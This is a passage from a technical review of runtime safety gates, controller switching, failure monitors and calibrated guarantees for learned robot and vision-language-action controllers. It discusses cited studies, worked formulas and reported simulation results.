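The robot always has a plan that the gate has found safe, so it stays safe even if both controllers are faulty. This holds only if the robot starts with a safe plan and the model is accurate. The drone controller of Sinha and colleagues also gives its task plan and fallback plan the same first command. It makes both plans itself, whereas Black-Box Simplex accepts plans from any backup controller.

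A gate that rejected every new plan would also be safe, but the learned controller would never act. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The robot always carries out the learned controller's command if every such command is recoverable, the backup controller finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the gate accepts every safe plan. In practice, a weak backup controller does not make the robot less safe, but it reduces coverage.

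The switching method was tested in two simulations, neither of which used a learned controller for the main task. In one, 12 robots started on a circle and had to cross to the opposite side while staying at least 1.7 units apart. The gate rejected the proposed plan 10 times. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

The other simulation used groups of F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup controller was a set of neural networks based on a collision-avoidance system designed mainly for two aircraft. With three aircraft and no Black-Box gate, two came within 175 feet of each other. With the gate set to a minimum of 1,500 feet, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, but with large detours. With the gate, the aircraft came as close as 1,600 feet,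 but their paths changed much less. With 15 aircraft, the networks alone caused a collision, while the gate kept the aircraft at least 1,500.5 feet apart.

These separations are close to the limit because the gate intervenes only when it has to. A small error in the model could therefore eliminate the margin, and the aircraft tests had no such errors. The checks could also finish too late. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft, so simulating 30 seconds of flight for 15 aircraft, one after another, would take about 8 seconds, but the controllers choose a new manoeuvre every 2 seconds. A late check would not make the aircraft unsafe, because they would follow the stored plan, but it would keep the main controller from acting.

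*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, a 2026 follow-up by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, does most of the calculation in advance for several fallback controllers and combines the results while the robot drives. Its gate took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at most, which is less than a tenth of the control step.

### When to give control back

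Phan and colleagues write that in the original Simplex systems, a controller that proposed an unrecoverable action stayed off until a person switched it back on. Nesti and colleagues' rover also waits for an operator after each safety stop. This is cautious, but every false alarm takes up someone's time.

If the gate returns control automatically, the robot may alternate rapidly between controllers, which engineers call *chattering*. For example, one step of braking may slow the robot just enough to make its state recoverable again. The learned controller then takes over and accelerates, and the gate triggers braking again. Jäger and colleagues (2026) note that chattering in safety filters makes movement less smooth and wears out the motors.

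The usual remedy is to set a stricter threshold for returning control to the learned controller than for taking it away. The simulated rover of Phan and colleagues brakes 0.41 m from an obstacle when moving at full speed, but gives control back only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m is the distance it covers in five steps at top speed. Nesti and colleagues use an index for the pendulum that is 0 when it is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The fallback takes over at 1 and gives control back at 0.1. Since the index grows with the square of the distance from balance, the pendulum has to return to within about a third of the distance from balance to the edge.

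Phan and colleagues also describe a return rule that simulates the learned controller for several steps and returns control to it only if the gate would not have to switch again during those steps. In their experiments, the exact settings of the return rules made little difference. As long as the gate keeps checking every action, the return rule affects coverage but not safety.

Separate thresholds can also reduce chattering in a confidence gate, for example by deferring when the score rises above 0.10 and returning control when it falls below 0.05. But if a robot stops in front of an unfamiliar stretcher, the stretcher stays in view and the score may never fall below 0.05. The robot would then need a person or a fallback that changes its view.

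### How two stable controllers can be unstable together

Rapid switching can wear out motors, and it can also make a robot's errors grow. Suppose a robot has a position error and a heading error. At each step, controller A halves both errors but also adds twice the old heading error to the position error. Controller B halves both but adds twice the old position error to the heading error. Either controller alone eventually brings both errors to zero, but alternating between them at every step can make the errors grow without limit.

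Suppose the position error starts at 0 and the heading error at 1. Under A alone, the position error goes 2, 2, 1.5, 1 and then keeps shrinking. If the controllers take turns, starting with A, the errors grow:

| Step | Controller | Position error | Heading error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | A | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 4.25 |
| 3 | A | 9 | 2.13 |
| 4 | B | 4.5 | 19.06 |

Each controller temporarily increases one error while reducing the other, and the switch happens just when the increased error is largest. If each controller instead runs for five steps at a time, the heading error falls from 1 to about 0.39 after both have run once, and both errors continue to shrink.

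Engineers call this minimum stay a *dwell time*. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) gives a condition for choosing it. Suppose that, without outside disturbances, each controller reduces any error to at most κρᵗ times its original size after t steps. Here κ allows for temporary growth, and ρ, which is below 1, sets how fast the error then shrinks. The errors stay bounded if the dwell time τ satisfies

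τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

This is the same as κρ^τ < 1, so each stay must be long enough to undo the temporary growth. With κ = 3 and ρ = 0.9, the minimum stay is 11 steps.

The filter in that study makes the system stay with whichever controller it has chosen. A safety gate cannot do this with the learned controller, because the gate may have to brake at the next step. Jäger and colleagues' 2025 path-tracking robot therefore has a dwell time only for the fallback. They set it to 12.45 s, the longest time the fallback needed to return the robot to the path in their simulations.

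They then tested the gate with two learned controllers, one of which they had deliberately stopped training early. They ran each arrangement 30 times on each track in simulation. The deviations are the largest distances from the path.

| Controller | Deviation, square track | Mean speed, square track | Deviation, curved track | Mean speed, curved track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback alone | 0.539 m | 0.490 m/s | 0.202 m | 0.498 m/s |
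| Learned controller alone | 1.375 m | 0.730 m/s | 0.227 m | 0.544 m/s |
| Learned controller with gate | 0.708 m | 0.492 m/s | 0.192 m | 0.543 m/s |
| Undertrained controller alone | 2.753 m | 0.805 m/s | 2.875 m | 0.784 m/s |
| Undertrained controller with gate | 0.936 m | 0.500 m/s | 0.589 m | 0.589 m/s |

The gate kept both learned controllers within the 1 m limit. But on the square track, the robot with the fully trained controller was hardly faster than the fallback alone and strayed further from the path. The dwell time probably explains much of this. The fallback drives at up to 0.5 m/s, so it covers about 6 m in 12.45 s, and the straight sections are only 7.5 m or 10 m long. After one switch at a corner, the fallback can therefore end up driving most of the next straight. On the curved track, where switching was apparently seldom needed, the robot kept the learned controller's speed.

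The deviation of 0.936 m is also well above the 0.681 m that the earlier simulations predicted. Jäger and colleagues attribute this to sharp turns that those simulations did not cover. The robot stayed within 1 m, but the calculation behind its switching rule was wrong for that track. To give the learned controller more time, they suggest an average dwell time, which allows some quick switches as long as the average time between switches is long enough.

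A robot could avoid abrupt switches by blending the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as danger approaches. But if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the blended command may send the robot straight at it. Jäger and colleagues (2026) give this kind of cancellation as one reason blended control is hard to prove safe.

### Neural Simplex: retraining before control returns

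If the learned controller has not changed, it may repeat the same mistake when it gets control back. Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex system therefore retrains it while the fallback is in control. The learned controller keeps proposing actions, but the robot does not carry them out. A simulation predicts what each action would have done, and training penalises the unrecoverable ones.

The penalties were essential, because a controller that never trains on its own mistakes can remain dependent on the gate to correct them. In a separate simulation, Phan and colleagues trained controllers to balance a pendulum. When they replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one and trained only on the replacement, the controllers still proposed unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs. When they kept the unrecoverable actions in the training data and penalised them, the controllers proposed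 none.

For the simulated rover, the gate switched to the fallback in 456 of 10,000 runs. The fallback then acted for an average of about 156 steps per affected run, which is longer than the initially trained controller's average run of 139 steps. Phan and colleagues used these periods for retraining and then tested the controller without the gate from 1,000 starting points:

| Controller | Proposed an unrecoverable action | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
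|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| After 20,000 updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| After 50,000 updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| After 71,000 updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates, which focused on situations where the controller had gone wrong, helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training. But the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the improvement might be smaller with a new layout.

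Their other main test was a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Too much insulin can be dangerous, and the controller cannot remove insulin once it has given it, so the fallback can only switch off the pump. The gate has to act before blood sugar is low, just as a robot has to brake before it reaches the wall. Phan and colleagues deliberately started with a badly trained controller, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterward.

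Retraining the learned controller does not invalidate a state-based gate, because the gate does not depend on how the controller works. Engineers would have to recalibrate a confidence threshold, which does depend on this.

### Who ends up in control

A gate can also hand over control permanently. *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026) simulates a search-and-rescue robot that has to find six people in a burning building within 500 steps. If the learned controller's next move would take the robot into or beside a known hazard, a backup planner chooses the move instead. In another version, the backup also takes over permanently if the robot stops making progress, meaning that it sees nothing new for 40 steps in a row.

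They tested five arrangements on the same 250 maps. Success means finding all six people. Hitting a wall, another obstruction or a person counts as a collision, but touching fire does not.

| Arrangement | Success | Collisions per run | Time per decision | Commands from the backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 43% | 117.7 | 12 ms | 0% |
| With gate | 30% | 0 | 40 ms | about 37% |
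| With gate and permanent fallback | 40% | 0 | 53 ms | about 65% |
| Backup planner alone | 36% | 0 | 129 ms | 100% |
| Less cautious planner alone | 94% | 0.2 | 274 ms | – |

The gate eliminated the recorded collisions but reduced success from 43% to 30%. Adding the permanent fallback raised the observed success rate to 40%, but the learned controller's coverage fell from about 63% to 35%, so the robot ran on the fallback most of the time.

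The gain from 30% to 40% is uncertain, since each figure has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The average share of people found barely changed, from 71% to 72%. The 40% success rate was also not significantly different from the 36% of the backup planner alone. But the combined system found more people on average than the backup planner and made decisions in less than half the time.

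The less cautious planner, which does not allow for the robot being knocked off course, did far better than any version with the learned controller. Dimša and colleagues suggest that the test maps may have suited it, because they had wide corridors where the robot was unlikely to be knocked off course. This planner was also the slowest, so the case for the learned controller depends on how much computing time is available.

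## Checking whether an alarm is worth acting on

A monitor that predicts failure well can still make a robot less successful, because its alarms may come too late or interrupt runs that were going to succeed.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, found a severe case among software agents built on language models. Their monitor had an AUROC of 0.94 on new tasks. When it predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action so that the agent could try again, or added a warning. On a set of research questions, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to between 35% and 39%. Two other agents lost little or nothing under the best settings. Vasudev and colleagues explain the difference with a simple count:

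change in success rate = failure rate × rescue rate − success rate × disruption rate

The failure and success rates are those without intervention. The rescue rate is the share of failing runs that the intervention saves, and the disruption rate is the share of successful runs that it spoils. Intervening therefore helps only if

failure rate > disruption rate / (rescue rate + disruption rate)

In a pilot on 50 simulated household tasks, intervention rescued about 12% of the runs that would have failed and disrupted about 56% of those that would have succeeded. At those rates, it should help only an agent that fails more than 82% of the time. This agent failed about 89% of the time, and its success rate rose by 2.8 percentage points in the full test of 202 tasks, as predicted. The 56% is a rough figure, though, because the agent succeeded in only about five of the 50 pilot tasks.

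### Finding the last moment to stop

In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) measured the deadline for an alarm directly. Their robot arm carried an object on a flat tray at full speed, and a run failed if the object fell off. They replayed a failed run and applied the emergency stop halfway to the fall. If the object stayed on the tray, they tried a later stop, and if it fell, an earlier one. They repeated this until they found the latest moment at which stopping still worked. They did this in simulation and on a real arm, where someone had to reset the scene after every attempt.

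In the tests, an alarm after the deadline counted as a false positive, even if the failure was real. In 254 real runs, 94.4% of the proposed monitor's alarms were correct and in time, and it missed few failures entirely. Every version of an existing novelty monitor raised an alarm in every run, so about half of its alarms were wrong or late.

The alarms came, on average, 93% of the way to the deadline. Shangguan and colleagues count this as a strength, since stopping earlier would waste more of the run. But in their example, the object falls after about 0.86 s, so an alarm at that point would leave less than 0.06 s to respond, which is shorter than two frames from their cameras.

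In the same example, the arm slowed down rather than stopping as the predicted risk rose. It finished in 1.3 s instead of the planned 1.2 s, whereas slowing down from the start would have taken at least 1.8 s. Frequent false alarms are tolerable when each one adds only a tenth of a second.

The deadline also depends on what the robot does after the alarm. In *CheckVLA*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated kitchen robot that rewrites the rest of its plan when the scene does not change as predicted. They count an alarm as timely only if the new plan takes effect while one of their tested repairs could still save the run. The monitor caught 77.9% of failures in time, with false alarms in 4.8% of successful runs. The repair rescued 16.9% of runs and spoiled 2.8%. These percentages are out of different totals, but the gap suggests many timely alarms did not save the run.

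### RESCUE: restarting from saved states

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ran the most thorough test of whether alarms are worth acting on. They tested two vision-language-action policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT (a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA), on simulated tabletop tasks. Of 1,562 episodes, 262 failed. The researchers saved the complete state of the simulator and policy every 8 or 10 steps, then restarted from those states 128,340 times to see what would have happened with different responses.

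From each saved state, the robot either continued with the same policy or first ran a fixed recovery script. In the script, the arm froze, lowered and released anything it was holding, and pulled back before the policy resumed. Restarted runs had only the time left in the original episode, and most included small random errors in the arm's movements.

The latest recoverable point is the last saved state from which at least one available response has a good enough chance of success:

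H = the largest t for which max P(success in the time left | state at t, response) ≥ 0.5

The maximum is over the available responses. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues often had only four restarts per state and response, so they used a cautious estimate of the chance of success, by which two successes in four were not enough. They ran up to 16 restarts where the result was close. The table shows how many failed episodes had any recoverable point.

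| Policy and conditions | Failed episodes | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, varied tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, varied tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, weakened further | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first row, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable when both responses were available. The other 32 were not recoverable from any saved state, so even a perfect alarm could not have made either response reliable. Among the failures that were recoverable, the median latest recoverable point was step 44 of 220 if the policy continued and step 64 with the script.

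In the last two rows, the policy was weaker because the simulation added larger random errors to its movements. The script made recovery less likely in both, probably because the policy's plan was often sound and only needed another try, while the script used up 20 to 30 of the remaining steps.

The chance of recovery can fall and then rise again. In a closer test of 20 failures, the chance of recovery with the script clearly did so in eight. An alarm before the latest recoverable point can therefore still come when that chance is low.

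### How late the alarms came

One monitor tracks how long it has been since the gripper last moved more than 1 cm between plans. On OpenVLA-OFT's failures, it raised the alarm at step 133 on average, long after the typical recoverable point. If the robot's only response was to continue, every monitor tested was late in more than half of the failures where the comparison was possible.

However, an alarm at a random time was also late in about 73% of OpenVLA-OFT's recoverable failures, because the chance to recover often ended early. On the varied tasks, alarms from a monitor modelled on the *SAFE* probe were no better timed than random ones. Lateness figures are therefore hard to interpret without comparing them with those for random alarms.

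### How many false alarms a robot can afford

A late alarm may still be useful if it saves time by stopping a hopeless run. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate when this is worthwhile for a robot that responds to every alarm by stopping, resetting the scene and starting again. They assign a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful run, so one reset counts as much as ten successful runs.

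A failed run needs a reset whether or not the robot stops early, so an alarm saves only the time that was left. A false alarm adds a reset and throws away a run that would have succeeded. The two balance when the false-alarm rate on otherwise successful runs is

f* = p/(1 − p) × d × c × s / (1 − c × u + C)

Here p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures the monitor detects, c is the cost of one step, and s is the number of steps saved per detected failure. In the denominator, the 1 accounts for the reset, and u is the number of steps a false alarm cuts from a successful run. C is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor.

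For OpenVLA-OFT on the varied tasks, p is 0.1372, d is 0.879 and s is 87. A typical successful run takes 97 steps, so c is 0.1/97, or about 0.00103. With u = 54.1 and C = 0.2972, the formula gives

f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.00103 × 87 / (1 − 0.056 + 0.297) = 1.01%

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. In 1,000 attempts, it would stop about 121 failing runs and save 0.09 resets' worth of time on each, or 11 resets' worth in total. It would also interrupt about 63 successful runs and lose 1.24 resets' worth on each, or 78 in total, which is about seven times what it saved.

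| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Failures detected | 87.9% | 51.9% |
| Steps saved per detected failure | 87 | 91 |
| Affordable false-alarm rate | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Actual false-alarm rate | 7.25% | 7.04% |
| Affordable rate for a perfect detector | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |

The perfect detector in the last row detects every failure at the first step. Even so, acting on its alarms is worthwhile only if it raises few false ones, because failures are uncommon and the benefit of stopping one is much smaller than the loss from a reset.

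The result does not depend much on the exact penalty for time. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues varied the time penalty for a successful run from 0.05 to 0.5 times the penalty for a reset, and using the monitor still led to a higher overall penalty than never intervening. By their formula, the two overall penalties would be equal only if the penalty for a successful run were about 1.3 times that for a reset.

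### When a 5% setting produces 26.5%

The monitors exceeded the acceptable false alarm rate partly because their thresholds did not work as intended. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set each threshold to give false alarms in 5% of successful runs in one set of recordings, then measured the rate on others. The rate was about 7% for the progress monitor. For one version of the monitor modelled on *SAFE*, it averaged 26.5% over three tests on tasks held out from training. Resetting whenever this monitor raised an alarm added about half a reset per completed task.

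*SAFE* sets its threshold using successful runs of tasks the monitor has already seen. The intended limit on false alarms applies to new runs of the same kind, but a new task can raise the scores of successful runs and push false alarms above that limit. The monitor may still rank failures above successes on the new task, so a good AUROC would not reveal the excess false alarms.

A false-alarm rate can also mislead if it is measured per step. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, trained a probe that picked out the steps just before a failure with an AUROC of 0.972. They set its threshold so that 5% of steps in simulated runs with undisturbed images exceeded it. The probe then started an average of 3.32 warnings per undisturbed run, although warnings were active only 2.63% of the time. Some of these warnings may have been justified,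 since the policy failed in 43 of 100 undisturbed runs in the main test. But a robot that stopped for help at each warning would rarely finish a run without interruption.

### Good predictions, poor decisions

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared five monitors under up to four sets of conditions, for a total of 15 combinations. The combinations passed in 61 of 75 cases when judged by five common measures of accuracy and timing. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of these measures, which combines precision, recall and detection time. All 15 combinations passed it, but it does not account for what happens after the alarm or what is lost by interrupting the robot. None of the 15 passed when judged by whether stopping and resetting led to smaller losses than never intervening.

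Beating random alarms also doesn't show that a monitor's alarms are worth acting on. A progress monitor deliberately reversed to raise alarms when the robot was making progress did better than random alarms at the same rate under all four sets of conditions.

Changing the response helped more than changing the monitor. Using the recovery script instead of a reset reduced the extra cost of the alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but for the two strong policies it still showed no benefit over never intervening. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise cost instead of aiming for 5% false alarms, five of eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms in the final test.

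But in three of six tests on the weakened policies, which failed often, the monitor modelled on *SAFE* needed fewer resets per completed task than never intervening. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per completed task, in conditions where 34% of runs failed. These gains did not pass the stricter 15-way comparison, which accounts for the similarity between variants of the same task.

All the evidence comes from simulation, and every failure was a run that reached the time limit. The study considered only assumed amounts of time and resets, not broken objects or injured people. It therefore gives good reason to doubt that these monitors save time on tabletop tasks, but it does not show that a robot working near people should ignore its alarms.

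### Adding the cost of a collision

Suppose some failed runs end in a collision unless the robot stops, and the monitor's alarm comes in time in all the failures it detects. Let x be the average collision cost per failed run, measured in resets. Each detected failure now saves an extra x. Starting again also becomes more expensive, because the next attempt may end in a collision too. With the OpenVLA-OFT figures, the formula becomes

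f* = 0.159 × 0.879 × (0.090 + x) / (1.241 + 0.159x)

The break-even rate reaches the monitor's actual 7.25% when x is about 0.60. If a reset costs $1 and a collision costs $5,950, as in the earlier delivery example, one collision in about 10,000 failed runs would be enough to justify the alarms.

This assumes that the alarms come before the collisions and that stopping and resetting are safe. If the alarm came in time for only 8.8% of collisions, a tenth of the original share, x would have to be about 32 instead of 0.60. If it came in time for less than 7.25%, acting on it would not be worthwhile, however much harm a collision did. The monitor would then interrupt successful runs more often than it prevented collisions in failing ones, and each new attempt would bring a new risk. A monitor that typically reacts at step 133 could easily miss collisions early in a run.

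### AEGIS: calling a stronger policy

*AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) had more success with alarms that hand control to a stronger policy. The weak policy, SmolVLA, is about a ninth the size of the strong one, π0.5. A probe on the weak policy's activations triggers the switch, but not during the first fifth of a run. The strong policy then acts for at least 30 steps before it can hand control back. The probe was a moderate predictor, with an AUROC of 0.764 early in the run.

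Chen tested whether the timing of the switches mattered by comparing AEGIS with blind switching, which used the strong policy equally often and at similar stages of a run but ignored the probe. Chen also compared it with switching at random steps at the same rate. The weak policy alone failed in 646 of 700 simulated runs.

| Arrangement | Failed runs recovered | Successful runs spoiled | Overall success |
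|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy alone | – | – | 7.7% |
| AEGIS | 65 (10.1%) | 10 | 15.6% |
| Blind switching | 30 (4.6%) | 17 | 9.6% |
| Random triggers | 33 (5.1%) | 10 | 11.0% |

AEGIS used the strong policy for 38% of steps and recovered about twice as many runs as either comparison, so the probe helped choose when to switch. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the simulator gave different results on different computers. When Chen repeatedly swapped in alternative results for the 212 cases that had them, AEGIS always led, but its median lead fell from about 5 percentage points to about 2.5.

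Using the strong policy throughout recovered 31.9% of failed runs, more than AEGIS did, but took roughly twice the computation, judging by the models' sizes. Returning to an earlier state and retrying with the same weak policy recovered 15.5%, although a real robot cannot always put objects back where they were.

AEGIS and the stop-and-reset tests differ partly in the effect of a false alarm. A reset always discards the current run, whereas a stronger policy can continue it and may still succeed. Chen also counts completed tasks without penalizing interruptions.

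The failure rates differ even more. The weak policy in AEGIS failed 92% of the time, so there were few successful runs to spoil, while OpenVLA-OFT failed in 14% of its runs on the varied tasks. AEGIS rescued 10.1% of failing runs and spoiled 18.5% of successful ones. Under Vasudev and colleagues' rule, switching at those rates helps only if the weak policy fails more than about 65% of the time. If the policy failed in 14% of runs, as OpenVLA-OFT did, switching at the same rates would reduce overall success by about 15 percentage points. Developers would have to measure both rates again for each pair of policies, because a better starting policy would probably change them and the 18.5% comes from only 54 runs.

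## What can be guaranteed, and under which assumptions

A guarantee puts an upper limit on how often something will go wrong in future runs, as long as its assumptions hold. The rates in the previous section describe only particular robots in particular tests. Researchers have developed three kinds of guarantee for robots that defer.

| Basis of the guarantee | What it promises | What must be true |
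|---|---|---|
| A mathematical model of the robot | The robot stays within stated limits in every run | The real robot, its surroundings and its state estimate stay within the errors the model allows |
| Recorded calibration runs | The gate misses failures, or raises false alarms, in at most a chosen share of new runs | New runs are statistically like the recorded ones |
| Learning theory | With high probability, the learned controller does almost as well as an expert until it stops | The expert's policy is among those the controller could have learned, and there is enough data |

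Simplex gates have guarantees of the first kind, and so does the drone controller of Sinha and colleagues. The drone provably stays within its limits at every step, for any wind in the assumed range, if it starts with a valid pair of plans and its vision locates it to within a set tolerance until the alarm goes off. Nobody can prove the second condition from a model of the drone's motion, because a network's errors on camera images can't be derived from physics.

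*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* proves only that the robot never chooses an action that its safety checks reject, however bad its learned parts are. The proof takes one line, since the robot chooses only among actions that have passed the checks. The guarantee does not cover hazards missing from the robot model or the obstacle map, such as a blind spot or a soft object, so an action that passes the checks can still cause a collision.

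### Why a limit per decision says little about an episode

Suppose a gate has a 0.1% chance of missing a failure at each decision. If the decisions are independent, its chance of missing at least one failure over an episode of 1,000 decisions is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 1,000 in under two minutes. To keep the chance of an error during an episode of that length to 5%, the chance of an error per decision would have to be about 0.005%.

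In practice, consecutive decisions are not independent, because the camera sees almost the same scene each time. The chance that an episode contains a miss could be as low as 0.1% if the misses all fall in the same few episodes, or as high as 100% if every episode has exactly one. A limit on the risk per decision therefore barely limits the risk per episode.

The usual remedy is to reduce each recorded run to one number and calibrate on those numbers. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, a 2026 paper on two-armed robots, uses the highest smoothed score in each run. Agia also calibrates STAC, the monitor that compares successive plans, on whole runs. This limits the chance of a false alarm at any point in a new successful run.

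### Calibrating on the first fault in each run

Most of these limits come from *conformal prediction*, which uses the rank of a new score among earlier ones. Suppose engineers have recorded 99 scores and then observe a new one under the same conditions. If nothing distinguishes the new score from the others, it is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 4% chance of being among the four lowest, whatever the scores measure.

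Sinha and colleagues use this fact to limit missed faults, where a *fault* is a perception error larger than the controller can tolerate:

1. Engineers record complete runs, including the robot's true state at each step.
2. In each run, they find the first step with a fault and keep the score from that step. They discard runs without a fault.
3. At each step of a new run, the gate ranks the current score among the ones they kept. It defers unless the score ranks near the bottom.

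With 99 recorded faults and a 5% limit, the gate defers when the current score reaches the fourth-lowest recorded score. It misses a new fault only if the fault scores below that, which has a 4% chance of happening.

Only the first fault in a run matters, because the drone's previous fallback plan is still valid when it occurs. An alarm at or before that moment is in time. Each run has at most one first fault, so correlation between steps does not affect the calculation.

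The full bound has three terms:

chance of missing a fault ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV(P, P′)

Here δ is the risk the engineers choose, and n is the number of recorded faults. The second term allows for rounding, because n recorded scores divide the ranks into steps of 1/(n + 1). P and P′ are the distributions of the robot's true state, estimated state and score at the first fault, in calibration and in use respectively. TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P′ give to the same event. If glare causes 5% of the recorded faults but 25% of those in use, the distance is at least 0.20, which raises a 5% limit to at least 25%.

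To keep the first two terms to 5% in total, engineers set δ to 5% − 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of recorded faults. δ is above zero only if n is more than 19. With 19 or fewer faults, the gate would have to defer at every step. A 1% limit requires more than 99 recorded faults.

The proof based on the drone's model covers what happens after a timely alarm, so Sinha and colleagues show that the chance of the robot breaking any of its limits during a run is also at most the sum of the three terms.

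The bound on missed faults holds however poor the score is, but a poor score reduces the robot's autonomy. If the score were pure noise, the gate with 99 recorded faults would defer on about 96% of steps, and the robot would stop almost immediately.

### The taxiing simulation

Sinha and colleagues tested the calibration in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. An aircraft taxied along a runway while a network used camera images to estimate its heading and its distance from the centre line. They had trained the network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the weather could worsen during a run. A fault was an error of more than 7° in heading or 1.3 m in position. The score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the fallback was to brake to a stop.

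The gate was calibrated on 100 runs and tested on another 900. The share of missed faults stayed within the bound at every risk setting, and there were hardly any false alarms even at settings as low as 5%. At a 10% setting, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the gate stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. In most of the others, the network's error had probably exceeded the tolerance without putting the aircraft in danger.

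The result was better than the required 10% limit, perhaps because a missed fault does not always take the aircraft off the runway. But the calibration and test runs had the same mix of weather, so the distance term was zero by design. The test supports the method under its assumptions and shows that 100 runs can be enough for a useful gate. The gate has not been tested in weather missing from the calibration runs.

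### Limiting missed failures and false alarms together

Many newer monitors limit only false alarms. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) sets a threshold that changes during a run, so that at most a chosen share of successful runs trigger an alarm. This method is attractive because it needs no recorded failures. But the guarantee doesn't limit missed failures, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

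Small differences in how the threshold is calculated also matter. Suppose engineers have 20 successful runs and want false alarms in at most 5% of new ones. The conformal rule sets the threshold at the highest of the 20 scores, and a new successful run has a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8%) of exceeding it. Using the second-highest score, which is the plain 95% point of the data, doubles that chance to 9.5%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) uses an uncorrected value of this kind and so describes its error level as approximate.

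*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) limits both kinds of error with VLA-TuG, a monitor that probes a vision-language-action policy's activations. An alarm counts as a detection only if it comes no later than the moment the mistake becomes apparent. A language model labels that moment from video.

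The calibration tests 181 possible thresholds. For each one, it calculates how likely the recorded results would be if the threshold broke one of the two limits. It accepts a threshold only if those results would be very unlikely. If none qualifies, it sets no threshold.

The resulting guarantee is stricter than the ordinary conformal one, which holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 20 recorded faults and a 5% limit, Sinha and colleagues' gate uses the lowest recorded score as its threshold and misses 4.8% of new faults on average. But the threshold depends on which 20 faults were recorded, and there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that it misses more than 10% of new faults. VLA-TuG's calibration has at least a 90% chance of producing only thresholds that meet both limits.

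Podolinsky and colleagues repeated the calibration in 14 simulated experiments with different divisions of the data. Each calibration used 92 to 120 failures and 66 to 90 successes. The table shows how often the limits held in the test. Its ranges cover different settings.

| Limit | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG, false alarms | 100% | 40–86% |
| VLA-TuG, early detection | 100% | 57–90% |
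| Ordinary conformal threshold, false alarms | 57–71% | at most 21% |

VLA-TuG's figures leave out the experiments in which it returned no threshold, which were 4 to 7 of the 14 for most settings. Some of its advantage may come from leaving out the harder cases. The ordinary threshold's 57–71% on familiar tasks does not necessarily violate its guarantee, since a limit that holds on average over calibration sets can fail for many individual ones.

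With both limits, engineers can also calculate how far to trust an alarm. If a share π of runs fail, the monitor detects at least a share β of failures, and it flags at most a share α of successes, then

chance that an alarm is right ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Suppose β is 60% and α is 30%. If 57% of runs fail, roughly the share in these calibration sets, at least 73% of alarms are correct. If only 14% fail, this minimum drops to 25%. Podolinsky and colleagues report lower limits of 58% to 71%, but a robot that rarely fails would have many more false alarms for each real one.

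### SeqRejectron: stopping when rival policies disagree

*Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives a learning-theory guarantee for a robot that learns by imitating an expert and then operates in surroundings where its actions have different effects. Its method, SeqRejectron, compares policies that all fit the training data.

Suppose every recorded drive by the expert took place on a dry road. One policy brakes 30 m before each bend in all weather, and another brakes earlier when the road looks white. Both match the recordings, so we cannot tell which one the expert follows. SeqRejectron drives with one matching policy and keeps a few others as *validators*. It continues only while all the validators would take the same action. On a snowy road, these two policies disagree before the first bend, so the car stops.

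If the expert's policy is among those the robot could have learned, it is one of the policies that match the recordings. A robot that stopped before departing from any matching policy would therefore never depart from the expert. Checking every matching policy could make the robot stop far too often, but Goel and colleagues prove that small sets of validators are enough. For example, there is a way to draw sets of at most 20 validators so that, for any matching policy, the robot stops too late in no more than 5% of the recorded test runs on average.

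SeqRejectron makes two promises, each with a chosen limit ε:

- *Completeness* means that the robot stops early in at most a share ε of runs in the training surroundings.
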